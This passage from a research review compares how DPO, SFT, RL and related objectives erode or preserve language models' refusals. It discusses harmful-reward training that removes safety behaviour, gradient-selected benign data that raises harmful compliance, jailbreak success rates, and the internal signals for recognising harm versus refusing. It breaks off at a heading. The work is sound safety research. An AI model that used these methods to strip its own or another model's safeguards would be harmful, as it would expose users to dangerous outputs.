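| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the requests used in training, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The training was meant only to increase refusals and never rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

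Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. For each answer in a pair, they add up the model's internal vectors at every token. They take the inner product of the two sums, which is large when the model represents the answers similarly, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Once the score was adjusted for answer length, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised refusals instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the preferred answer, also prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less. So did training on a dataset of more varied answers labelled by people, in which the preferred answers became more likely during training.

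Ordinary DPO can therefore help or harm, depending on how clearly the two answers in each pair differ. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), DPO on refusals paired with compliant answers kept a Hausa model's refusal rate on harmful prompts at 100% and cut its refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% after SFT to 11.0%. But DPO can fail even when the answers differ clearly. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), three attempts to use DPO to teach a small Portuguese model to refuse all failed to stop it complying with harmful requests, including one that paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers.

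Reversed preference data usually pairs a harmful answer with a refusal, and such pairs are the least prone to displacement. An attacker is therefore less likely to encounter displacement than a developer refining a model that already refuses most of the time.

### Preference training for helpfulness

Many developers use DPO to make answers more helpful without considering its effect on refusals. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured that effect in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took an OLMo-2-1B model at an early point in pretraining and made several versions that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining text. Every version then had the same SFT, which included safety examples. They then applied either DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general preference data, or GRPO on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They counted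 refusals on harmful requests from three test sets by matching stock phrases, and a separate classifier agreed with those counts 97% to 99% of the time.

| Last text seen in pretraining | Refusals lost in DPO, points | Refusals lost in GRPO, points |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 32.2 | 16.9 |
| Harmful scenarios with safety critiques | 24.0 | 6.1 |

The loss under DPO varied widely by test. For the web-text version, it was 11.7 points on AdvBench, 33.0 on BeaverTails and 51.9 on the unsafe half of XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. A lower learning rate reduced the loss.

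DPO did about twice as much damage as GRPO to the web-text version, but the table can't be used to rank the methods because the two runs differed in data, aims and amount of training. Both methods can erode refusals as a side effect. The GRPO figure is also much larger than the near-zero average loss on other tasks, including safety tests, that Chen and colleagues found after GRPO on a number puzzle. Chen and colleagues used larger, fully pretrained models, while Lu and colleagues used a small model at an early stage of training, whose accuracy on the task it was learning rose from near zero to 59%.

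The safety text made refusals more durable under later training, though it did not make the model refuse more after SFT. Most of the benefit disappeared when Lu and colleagues put other web text after the safety text. The benefit also shrank from about 9 points under DPO to about half a point when they added the same amount of safety text to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Current models are trained on at least that much, so small additions of safety text would probably do little for them. The model trained with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between its answers and those of the model trained without it.

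### Six objectives on harmless data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, set out to compare training objectives while holding everything else fixed. They fine-tuned instruct models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of harmless material: school mathematics from GSM8K, engineering questions from SuperGPQA, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. The architecture, the learning rate and the total number of training tokens were the same for each objective, and all runs used LoRA. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested:

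- odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer to the SFT loss
- SFT with a KL penalty
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each request
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model ties that behaviour to being asked for it

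They then put harmful requests from StrongREJECT into five well-known jailbreak prompts and counted how often the models gave harmful answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the jailbreaks and over all amounts of training, were:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.4% ± 1.7 |
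| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.5% ± 1.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 12.0% ± 1.8 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |

(The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.)

The differences between objectives are small. Outside mathematics, no two objectives are more than 1.6 points apart and all the intervals overlap. In mathematics, ORPO has the lowest rate, 1.7 points below SFT, but their intervals also overlap. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable than the others, but these averages do not support that. In mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest rate, and the KL penalty, which they describe as protective, has the highest.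 The penalty's weight was only 0.001, so it may have had little effect on the jailbreak results.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that models trained with different objectives were about equally vulnerable after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but diverged between 200,000 and 400,000. On mathematics, vulnerability to one of the jailbreaks rose fastest under SFT and DPO and ended lowest under ORPO. Across five models, the results grouped by model at 25,000 tokens and had begun to group by objective by 400,000. Short fine-tuning runs, or averages over different amounts of training, may therefore hide differences between methods that appear only in longer runs.

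After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the model trained with ORPO had a harmful-answer rate of 8.7%, compared with 9.3% for the one trained with inoculation prompting. But it solved only 60.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 73.5%. Some of ORPO's apparent robustness could simply come from the model having learned less.

A separate test measured the models' agreement with statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic personalities. With 400,000 tokens or more, agreement rose under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting but not measurably under ORPO or the KL penalty. Inoculation prompting and the KL penalty look quite different on this test than on the jailbreaks, so a method's resistance to one kind of change is a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

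The comparison also favours DPO and ORPO because their rejected answers included unsafe ones, while plain SFT had no safety information. DPO still came within about a point of SFT on every dataset, so training on preference pairs gave little protection even when some rejected answers were unsafe. ORPO, with the same kind of information, did better in mathematics. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that its SFT term keeps the model close to the preferred answers, which DPO alone does not do. This agrees with what Razin's group found after adding an SFT term to DPO, but it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require an SFT run that also learned from safety examples, because such examples can reduce the damage by themselves.

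On this evidence, how a comparison in the loss affects refusals depends on which answers the training compares, how different they are, and whether another term in the loss keeps the preferred answer likely. None of the six objectives trains on answers that the model samples as it learns, so the experiment does not show how much that part of RL matters.

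## What explains the difference between the two kinds of training

RL and SFT differ in what they reward, whose answers the model learns from, and how far they move the model from its starting point. Any of these differences could explain why RL removes refusals thoroughly in some studies and barely reduces them in others, but most studies change all three at once. A short mathematical argument isolates the effect of the reward. Two studies from 2025 nearly separate the effects of the other two, although both measured lost abilities more than lost refusals.

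### What the training rewards

Cho and colleagues' theoretical argument for the safety of RL on checkable tasks relies on the formula for the model that maximizes the RL objective, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula.

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. (Cho and colleagues group answers into "token paths", each with a fixed chance of being correct and of being safe, but the algebra is the same.) For any candidate set of probabilities q, the objective is

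F(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Define a weight for each answer, w(y) = exp(R(y)/β). Since R(y) equals β log w(y), the two sums combine into one:

F(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) w(y))]

The products p(y)w(y) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, q*(y) = p(y)w(y)/Z, and the objective becomes

F(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so F is highest when q equals q*. The ideal result of KL-penalised RL is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one.

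The effect on safety follows directly. Let s(y) be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let E be the average over the starting model's answers. Safety before training is E[s], and after training it is E[sw]/E[w]. Because E[sw] = E[s]E[w] + Cov(s, w),

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Safety falls when harmful answers tend to have larger weights, rises when safe answers do, and stays the same when the covariance between an answer's weight and its safety is zero. Cho and colleagues state this result as an upper limit on the change in safety, but their proof gives the exact value.

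Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. The formula gives these results:

| Reward | β | Weight of a refusal | Weight of compliance | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | any | equal | equal | 90% |
| 1 for compliance, 0 for refusal | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 76.8% |
| 1 for compliance, 0 for refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 54.9% |
| 1 for compliance, 0 for refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 22,026 | 0.04% |
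| 1 for refusal, 0 for compliance | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1 | 98.5% |

In the third row, the mean weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39, or about 1.64. The average of s times w is 0.9 because only refusals count as safe and their weight is 1. The covariance is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.64, or about −0.575. Dividing by 1.64 gives about −0.35, so refusals fall from 90% to about 55%.

The same formula therefore covers both harmful and harmless rewards. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both scored harmful answers higher, which made the covariance strongly negative. A reward that scores refusal and compliance equally leaves the covariance at zero. The same algorithm can remove a model's refusals or leave them intact, so whether RL is safe depends on the reward.

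The formula describes the ideal model that training moves toward, but training can stop far from it. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for their 32B model. At 0.001, a correct answer has a weight of exp(1000), so the ideal model would practically never give a wrong answer to a training problem that it could sometimes solve. Training with early stopping ends well before the model reaches that point.

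Cho and colleagues offer a second guarantee for cases where safety and reward are related. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative change in each answer's probability. In the example with β = 0.5, this limit is 1.17, while the actual change was only 0.35. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 doesn't rule out any change.

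### One prompt at a time

The proof maximises the objective separately for each prompt, as if the model were a lookup table that could change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other. A neural network cannot do this, because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

The formula does not describe how mathematics training affects the model's responses to harmful requests, because neither the reward nor the KL penalty applies to prompts outside the training data. For the mathematics problems themselves, it correctly gives a covariance of zero, because practically every answer is safe and s hardly varies. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward achieves independence by being zero outside the target task. But a reward on prompts that never come up in training does not affect the weights, whatever its value.

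A first-order approximation shows what the proof leaves out. Suppose training takes a small step of size η on answer y to a mathematics problem x, and the answer's advantage is A. The log-probability of refusing a harmful request x′ then changes by about

η · A · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(refusal | x′)]

where the dot between the gradients is an inner product. In a lookup table, different prompts use different numbers, so the product is always zero. In a network it can be positive or negative, and the reward doesn't determine which.

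The product can be large even when the data is harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers selected 100 benign examples whose gradients pointed the same way as those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. SFT on these examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same kind of data. RL also updates shared weights, which could explain why Cho and colleagues' 32B model gave more harmful answers on their largest test set after RL on mathematics. The theorem explains why mathematics training creates no direct incentive to remove refusals, but it doesn't prove that such training leaves them intact.

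Reward also can't explain the damage from SFT, which has no reward. SFT on harmless data can damage refusals even though, like RL on mathematics, it gives the model no incentive to stop refusing. The difference between the two methods on harmless tasks therefore has to come from the side effects of learning, which the two studies from 2025 examined.

### How far the model moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL has smaller side effects because, of all the ways to solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the starting model. In Cho and colleagues' formula, when the reward is all-or-nothing and β is close to zero, reweighting discards the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.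 They also prove that, even without a KL penalty, RL converges on the closest solution, under conditions that they concede a neural network doesn't strictly meet.

For example, suppose a model gives a short correct solution to a problem 30% of the time, a long correct solution 10% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The nearest model that is always right gives the short solution 75% of the time and the long one 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. SFT on a teacher that always writes the long solution also produces a model that is always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. The extra divergence comes from copying the teacher's style and doesn't make the model more accurate.

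To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the science answers. When the two kinds of model were equally good at the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their performance on six benchmarks of existing skills, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs. A robot-control model showed the same pattern. For SFT on the science questions, the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping existing skills was much the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

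Training many language models to completion takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network. They trained it to label pictures of handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot while training on digits alone. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity, while one version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

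The KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

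The task was so simple that they could then calculate which labels would make the network always right while changing it as little as possible. SFT never has such labels in practice, but when trained on them, the network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These results are good evidence that the damage from SFT comes from the answers it usually uses, rather than from copying answers in itself.

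The six benchmarks for the language models cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and writing code, but not refusals. Refusals might behave like these abilities, but they could also be more fragile, since Qi and colleagues found that training on ten examples can undo most of them. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge. Their finding fills the gap in Cho and colleagues' proof with an observed pattern that nobody has shown to hold for refusals.

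### Whose answers, and how recent

If distance from the starting model causes the damage, SFT on the model's own answers should cause much less of it. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a third method to their comparison of SFT and GRPO. Before training, they sampled five answers per prompt from each model, then fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. Their ordinary SFT runs used correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

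The table gives the results for their two smallest models. The first number in each cell is the average drop in score, in percentage points, on five other tasks, two of which are safety tests. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

| Model and new task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | SFT on the model's own answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 26.2 / 61.1 | 6.9 / 52.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
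| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 28.9 / 48.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number puzzle | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | 25.3 / 796.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 6.2 / 47.8 | 3.0 / 25.0 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 / 9.2 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, number puzzle | 29.5 / 846.6 | 19.5 / 896.1 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

(Both are instruct models. A negative loss is a small improvement.)

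Averaged over the six rows, the loss was about 21 points for SFT on the larger model's answers, 17 for SFT on the model's own answers and less than one for GRPO. Who wrote the answers therefore explains little of the difference by itself. Training on the models' own answers did less damage than training on the larger model's answers when the new task was instruction following, but slightly more when it was general knowledge.

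How recently the model had written the answers mattered more. Chen and colleagues also ran a version of SFT that sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data. On instruction following and general knowledge, this version matched or beat ordinary SFT at the new task and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run came almost as close to GRPO's results as this version did. A plausible reason is that the model soon stops writing answers like those it wrote before training. Further passes over the old answers would then teach it to reproduce their particular wording, whereas fresh samples reflect what it has already learned.

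These experiments also weaken two other explanations for RL's advantage. The first is the KL penalty, but GRPO had similar gains and losses with and without it, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. The second is the advantage calculation, or more generally the fact that RL makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely. Lai and colleagues proposed a version of this explanation in 2025. Chen and colleagues tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison within a group. When trained on the number puzzle with REINFORCE, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 11.9 points on the puzzle and lost nothing elsewhere. With SFT, it gained 10.4 points and lost 29.2 elsewhere. The two gains are almost equal, so the amount learned can't account for the difference in losses.

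Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way, using their science questions. RL that learned only from correct samples caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares correct answers with incorrect ones from a fixed dataset, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection came from sampling during training rather than from learning from comparisons. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that DPO left models about as vulnerable to jailbreaks as SFT did.

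In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found limits to RL's protection against forgetting. They represented a model as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and moved the second towards a target. An RL-like update moved the new hump and left the old one in place, while an SFT-like update pulled probability away from the old hump. When the target was far enough away, the RL-like update began to cause forgetting too. When a single hump represented both, the RL-like update caused slightly more forgetting than the SFT-like one.

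The simulation's two-peaked distribution is a crude approximation of a language model, but it may help explain an apparent exception. Lu and colleagues' small model refused fewer harmful requests after GRPO, perhaps because it started with almost no ability at its new task and so had to change a lot to learn it. The RL runs that preserved refusals mostly started with models that could already do much of the task.

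Chen and colleagues' figures also show that KL divergence predicts loss less well than *RL's Razor* suggests. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, but between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had the smaller loss in four of the six rows. Across all their runs, the correlation between divergence and loss was a moderate 0.52. Part of the weakness comes from pooling tasks whose divergences differ in scale. On the number puzzle, the Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO and no loss, while on general knowledge Qwen lost 14 points with a divergence of only 3.0. A developer who set the same limit on KL divergence for every task would therefore sometimes stop harmless training and allow damaging training.

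### Evidence from safety training

Chen and colleagues report their two safety tests only as part of an average, so the clearest evidence that these explanations apply to safety comes from studies of the opposite process, teaching a model to refuse. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three ways to add safety training to reasoning models. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability a model loses when it learns to be safe. The first method trains the model on an external teacher's answers, the second trains it on safe answers it wrote beforehand, and the third corrects it token by token on answers it samples during training.

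Averaged over five model configurations, copying the external teacher gave the worst results and training on current samples gave the best, for both safety and reasoning. This matches the pattern in Chen and colleagues' averages, with safety measured separately. However, training on current samples also replaces copying with token-by-token correction, so the recency of the samples may not explain all of its advantage over the second-best method.

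Training a model on answers it did not write can also make it refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse a narrow range of requests while still answering harmless questions on the same subject. When they replaced external answers with checked answers from the model itself, unnecessary refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. A model's own answers can be harder to collect, though. After one attempt per prompt, about 20% of the prompts had no acceptable refusal, and repeated attempts reduced that share to 0.2%.

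How far fine-tuning moves a model can affect its safety even when the training answers stay the same. The adaptive penalty in *Learning to Stay Safe* reduced harmful answers without changing the SFT data, by restricting updates when the estimated safety risk rose. The paper concludes that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that don't adapt, and is not fundamental. Because the restriction depends on estimated risk, the result is better evidence about movement in an unsafe direction than about distance in general.

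### The harmful-reward studies reconsidered

Together these findings explain why RL removed more refusals than SFT in the harmful-reward studies but did less damage to the model's other abilities. A harmful reward penalises refusals, and when the training prompts are themselves harmful requests, staying close to the starting model does little to protect them, because the closest model that earns the reward is one that complies and is otherwise unchanged. The other abilities survive, as they do in harmless RL, because the reward doesn't penalise them and RL stays close to the starting model.

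But this reading also exposes a flaw in the comparison, because the studies varied the source of the training text as well as the training method. In the experiments of both Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the SFT runs learned from supplied answers, while the RL runs learned from answers the model wrote itself. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the source can matter a great deal, since training on another model's answers caused large losses on unrelated tasks even when those answers were correct and harmless. Some of the drop in mathematical performance in Feng and colleagues' SFT runs may therefore be unrelated to the harmfulness of the training answers.

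The source of the answers may also have affected the harm scores. SFT teaches a model to write answers like those in its data, so vague or hedged examples limit how harmful it becomes. RL gives the model no fixed example to copy and keeps favouring whichever answers score higher. Liu and colleagues noticed that their SFT models often included disclaimers. The models could have kept this habit from their safety training or learned it from the supplied answers.

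The studies of harmless training share the flaw, since Cho and colleagues also trained their SFT models on other models' solutions. Unfamiliar answers make SFT look like a clumsy attack in the harmful studies and a careless way to teach in the harmless ones. Both sets of studies could therefore be overstating how much the choice between RL and SFT matters.

Even if the two methods used the same starting model, prompts and scorer and reached the same final skill, they would still train on different answers. A fair test must therefore also vary where the answers come from and when they were sampled. One group of models would copy answers from elsewhere, a second would copy answers the model gave before training, a third would copy new answers sampled from the model on each pass, and a fourth would use RL. If SFT on new answers did as well as RL, the source of the answers would explain the gap.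 If RL still did better, the way it scores and compares answers would explain more of the gap.

The second group would be hard to set up with a harmful reward, because a model with good safety training gives few harmful answers to copy. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran such a test, and no other known study has. For harmless tasks, Chen and colleagues have already trained all four groups on instruction following and general knowledge. Their runs included the two safety tests, so separate scores for those tests would largely settle whether SFT on fresh answers preserves refusals as well as RL does.

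## What each kind of training leaves intact inside the model

A model that answers harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish these two failures, although they need different remedies. If the model has lost the ability to recognise harm, it needs more or better safety data, but if it still recognises harm, whatever turns recognition into refusal needs repair.

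RL usually keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does, so it could leave more of the safety training in place even when it removes the refusals. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used each method to make models comply with harmful requests. The RL models still identified harmful requests as harmful, while the SFT models largely did not. But the SFT runs also destroyed most of the models' ability to do arithmetic, so the contrast may not hold for SFT in general.

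### Recognition and refusal as separate signals

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. To find a concept in them, researchers often average the activations for two groups of prompts and subtract:

direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

The farther a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the model expresses the concept. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used such a direction to control refusal. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions.

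A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a direction in its activations that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harm from refusal by using harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones they refuse. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow the request, they resembled those for requests the model accepts. The model therefore seems to encode harm first and refusal slightly later. When the researchers left out the formatting tokens, Llama-3's refusal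 rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%.

Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. On harmless prompts, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Pushing the models towards refusal therefore did not make them judge the prompt harmful.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation between the harm and refusal directions in the two models that Kabir and Tiganj used. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions are most similar around the twelfth layer and least similar in the late layers. Chua and colleagues also found that a model can detect harmful content while writing it, even after failing to detect the harm in the request.

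### Equal compliance, different judgements

Kabir and Tiganj trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 harmful requests. The RL runs used GRPO, with a judge model's score for harmful compliance as the reward, and the SFT runs trained the models to copy harmful answers. For reference, the researchers also edited the weights of a third pair of models directly. All six models scored above 4.5 out of 5 for harm on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, where the original Qwen model had scored 1.04 and 1.60.

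In the first test, the models judged harmful requests instead of answering them. They rated how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. Kabir and Tiganj took the ratings from the probabilities the models gave to the multiple-choice labels, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the result. The RL models' ratings stayed close to the original models', while the SFT models' ratings collapsed. The directly edited Llama model also kept its judgement, but the edited Qwen model lost some of it.

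In the second test, the prompt included an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering. The table shows average harm scores on AdvBench with and without this instruction, along with three measures of ability and honesty.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, told to reflect | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 1.04 | – | 71.3 | 68.9 | 62.9 |
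| Qwen, RL | 4.99 | 1.53 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen, SFT | 4.54 | 4.29 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama, original | – | – | 84.6 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama, RL | 4.98 | 2.56 | 81.5 | 60.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.7 | 23.6 | 41.4 |

Reflection greatly reduced the harm from the RL models but barely affected the SFT models. It did not make the RL models safe. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, Qwen's average of 1.53 would mean that about 13% of its answers were still fully harmful, and Llama's average of 2.56 would mean about 39%.

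Kabir and Tiganj take the two tests together as evidence that RL leaves a model able to recognize harm but changes how it responds. Both tests lack a useful control. The first included only harmful requests, so a model that labeled everything harmful would also have scored well. The second compared plain requests with requests that carried a safety instruction, but did not try a neutral instruction of similar length. The RL models had learned to comply with requests presented in one way, so any unfamiliar wording around the request could have produced some of the improvement. The drop is probably too large for unfamiliar wording to explain all of it.

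### Comparing the activations

The researchers also compared the models' activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They used two measures that compare how each model arranges the prompts relative to one another. Comparing individual activation values would be misleading, because the same information can sit in different places in each model.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table for each model of how much its activations differ between every pair of prompts, then measures how well the two tables agree. Suppose the original model represents requests about fraud and about malware as similar and a request for a recipe as very different. If the trained model does the same, the two tables agree and RSA is high. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same kind of arrangement directly:

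CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are matrices of the two models' activations, with one row per prompt and each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when the two sets of activations match apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when they are unrelated.

By both measures, the RL models stayed closest to the originals. They changed mainly in the later layers, whereas the SFT models changed at every depth. Chua and colleagues found recognition of harm and refusal furthest apart in the later layers, so RL may mostly have changed how the model acts when it recognizes harm. This is only weak evidence, because the layers nearest the output have to change in any model that starts to give different answers.

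The RL models lost their refusals across many kinds of harm, even though they remained similar to the original model. Kabir and Tiganj also trained RL models on only eight requests each, all from one category of harm, such as deception or security risks. These models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across sixteen categories, with only slightly higher scores in the category used for training. Their activations resembled one another's more than the original model's, so training on different harms had changed them in similar ways. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a possible reason. By removing weights and measuring the effect, it found that different kinds of harmful output rely on heavily overlapping weights, few of which are also used to answer trivia questions.

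### How damaging the SFT runs were

The SFT models lost much of their general ability as well as their safety training. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 84.6% to 0.7%, and its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 68.3% to zero. Both SFT models also dropped by more than 35 points on IFEval, the instruction-following test. The judgement and reflection tests both require the model to follow an instruction, so a model this damaged would do badly even if it still registered harm internally.

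SFT can make a model comply without doing this much damage. Liu and colleagues' SFT runs used the same two models and the same number of harmful requests, yet Qwen lost almost no accuracy on ordinary tasks. The studies used different benchmarks, but that can hardly explain why one SFT-trained Qwen kept its abilities and the other could barely do school mathematics. Kabir and Tiganj used one small training set and one SFT recipe per model, and their recipe seems to have been unusually harsh. To separate lost recognition from general damage, they would need an SFT model that complied as often and could still do arithmetic.

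RL also lowered test scores, mostly for Llama. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Its score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 64.1% to 49.1%, and its accuracy on questions about virtues and vices fell from 87.0% to 70.2%. The RL-trained Qwen model stayed within three points of the original on TruthfulQA and BBQ. It also responded better to the instruction to reflect, so the claim that RL leaves a model otherwise intact fits Qwen better than Llama.

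### Recognition after other kinds of fine-tuning

Gentler SFT can remove a model's refusals while leaving its recognition of harmful requests in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept unseen harmful requests, but their internal harm signal at the end of the request hardly changed. The models had generated the training answers themselves, with their refusals suppressed, and SFT is sometimes less disruptive when a model trains on its own answers. Kabir and Tiganj asked for an explicit judgement instead of measuring an internal signal, and a model could keep the signal but lose the ability to report it.

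The reasoning models Yong and Bach studied, most of them trained by SFT, also answered harmful requests that they could still correctly classify as harmful. So RL is not the only kind of training after which a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a larger internal change after harmful fine-tuning of models for code generation, which turned the directions related to harm by 54.4° on average. Two unrelated directions in activations with thousands of dimensions would be almost 90° apart, so the directions changed substantially but were not completely replaced. The models may still recognise harm, because harmful and harmless prompts could still be easy to separate along the new direction. The same training cut the probability that a reply would open with a refusal from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

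*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines the reverse process, teaching models to refuse, and confirms that the training objective affects how a model represents refusal. The researchers started from pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each separately with SFT, with SFT that included written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and with ORPO, which adds a preference comparison to SFT. The three methods produced different refusal directions in every model, and those from SFT and ORPO were the most alike. In Llama, attacks succeeded on 34.3% of StrongREJECT prompts after ordinary SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

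Nguyen and colleagues left out online RL because it generates its own training data, which would have kept them from holding the data fixed. Their ORPO runs already used a somewhat different dataset from the two kinds of SFT. Their results give reason to expect RL to leave its own internal traces, but don't show what those traces would be.

### Detecting an eroded model

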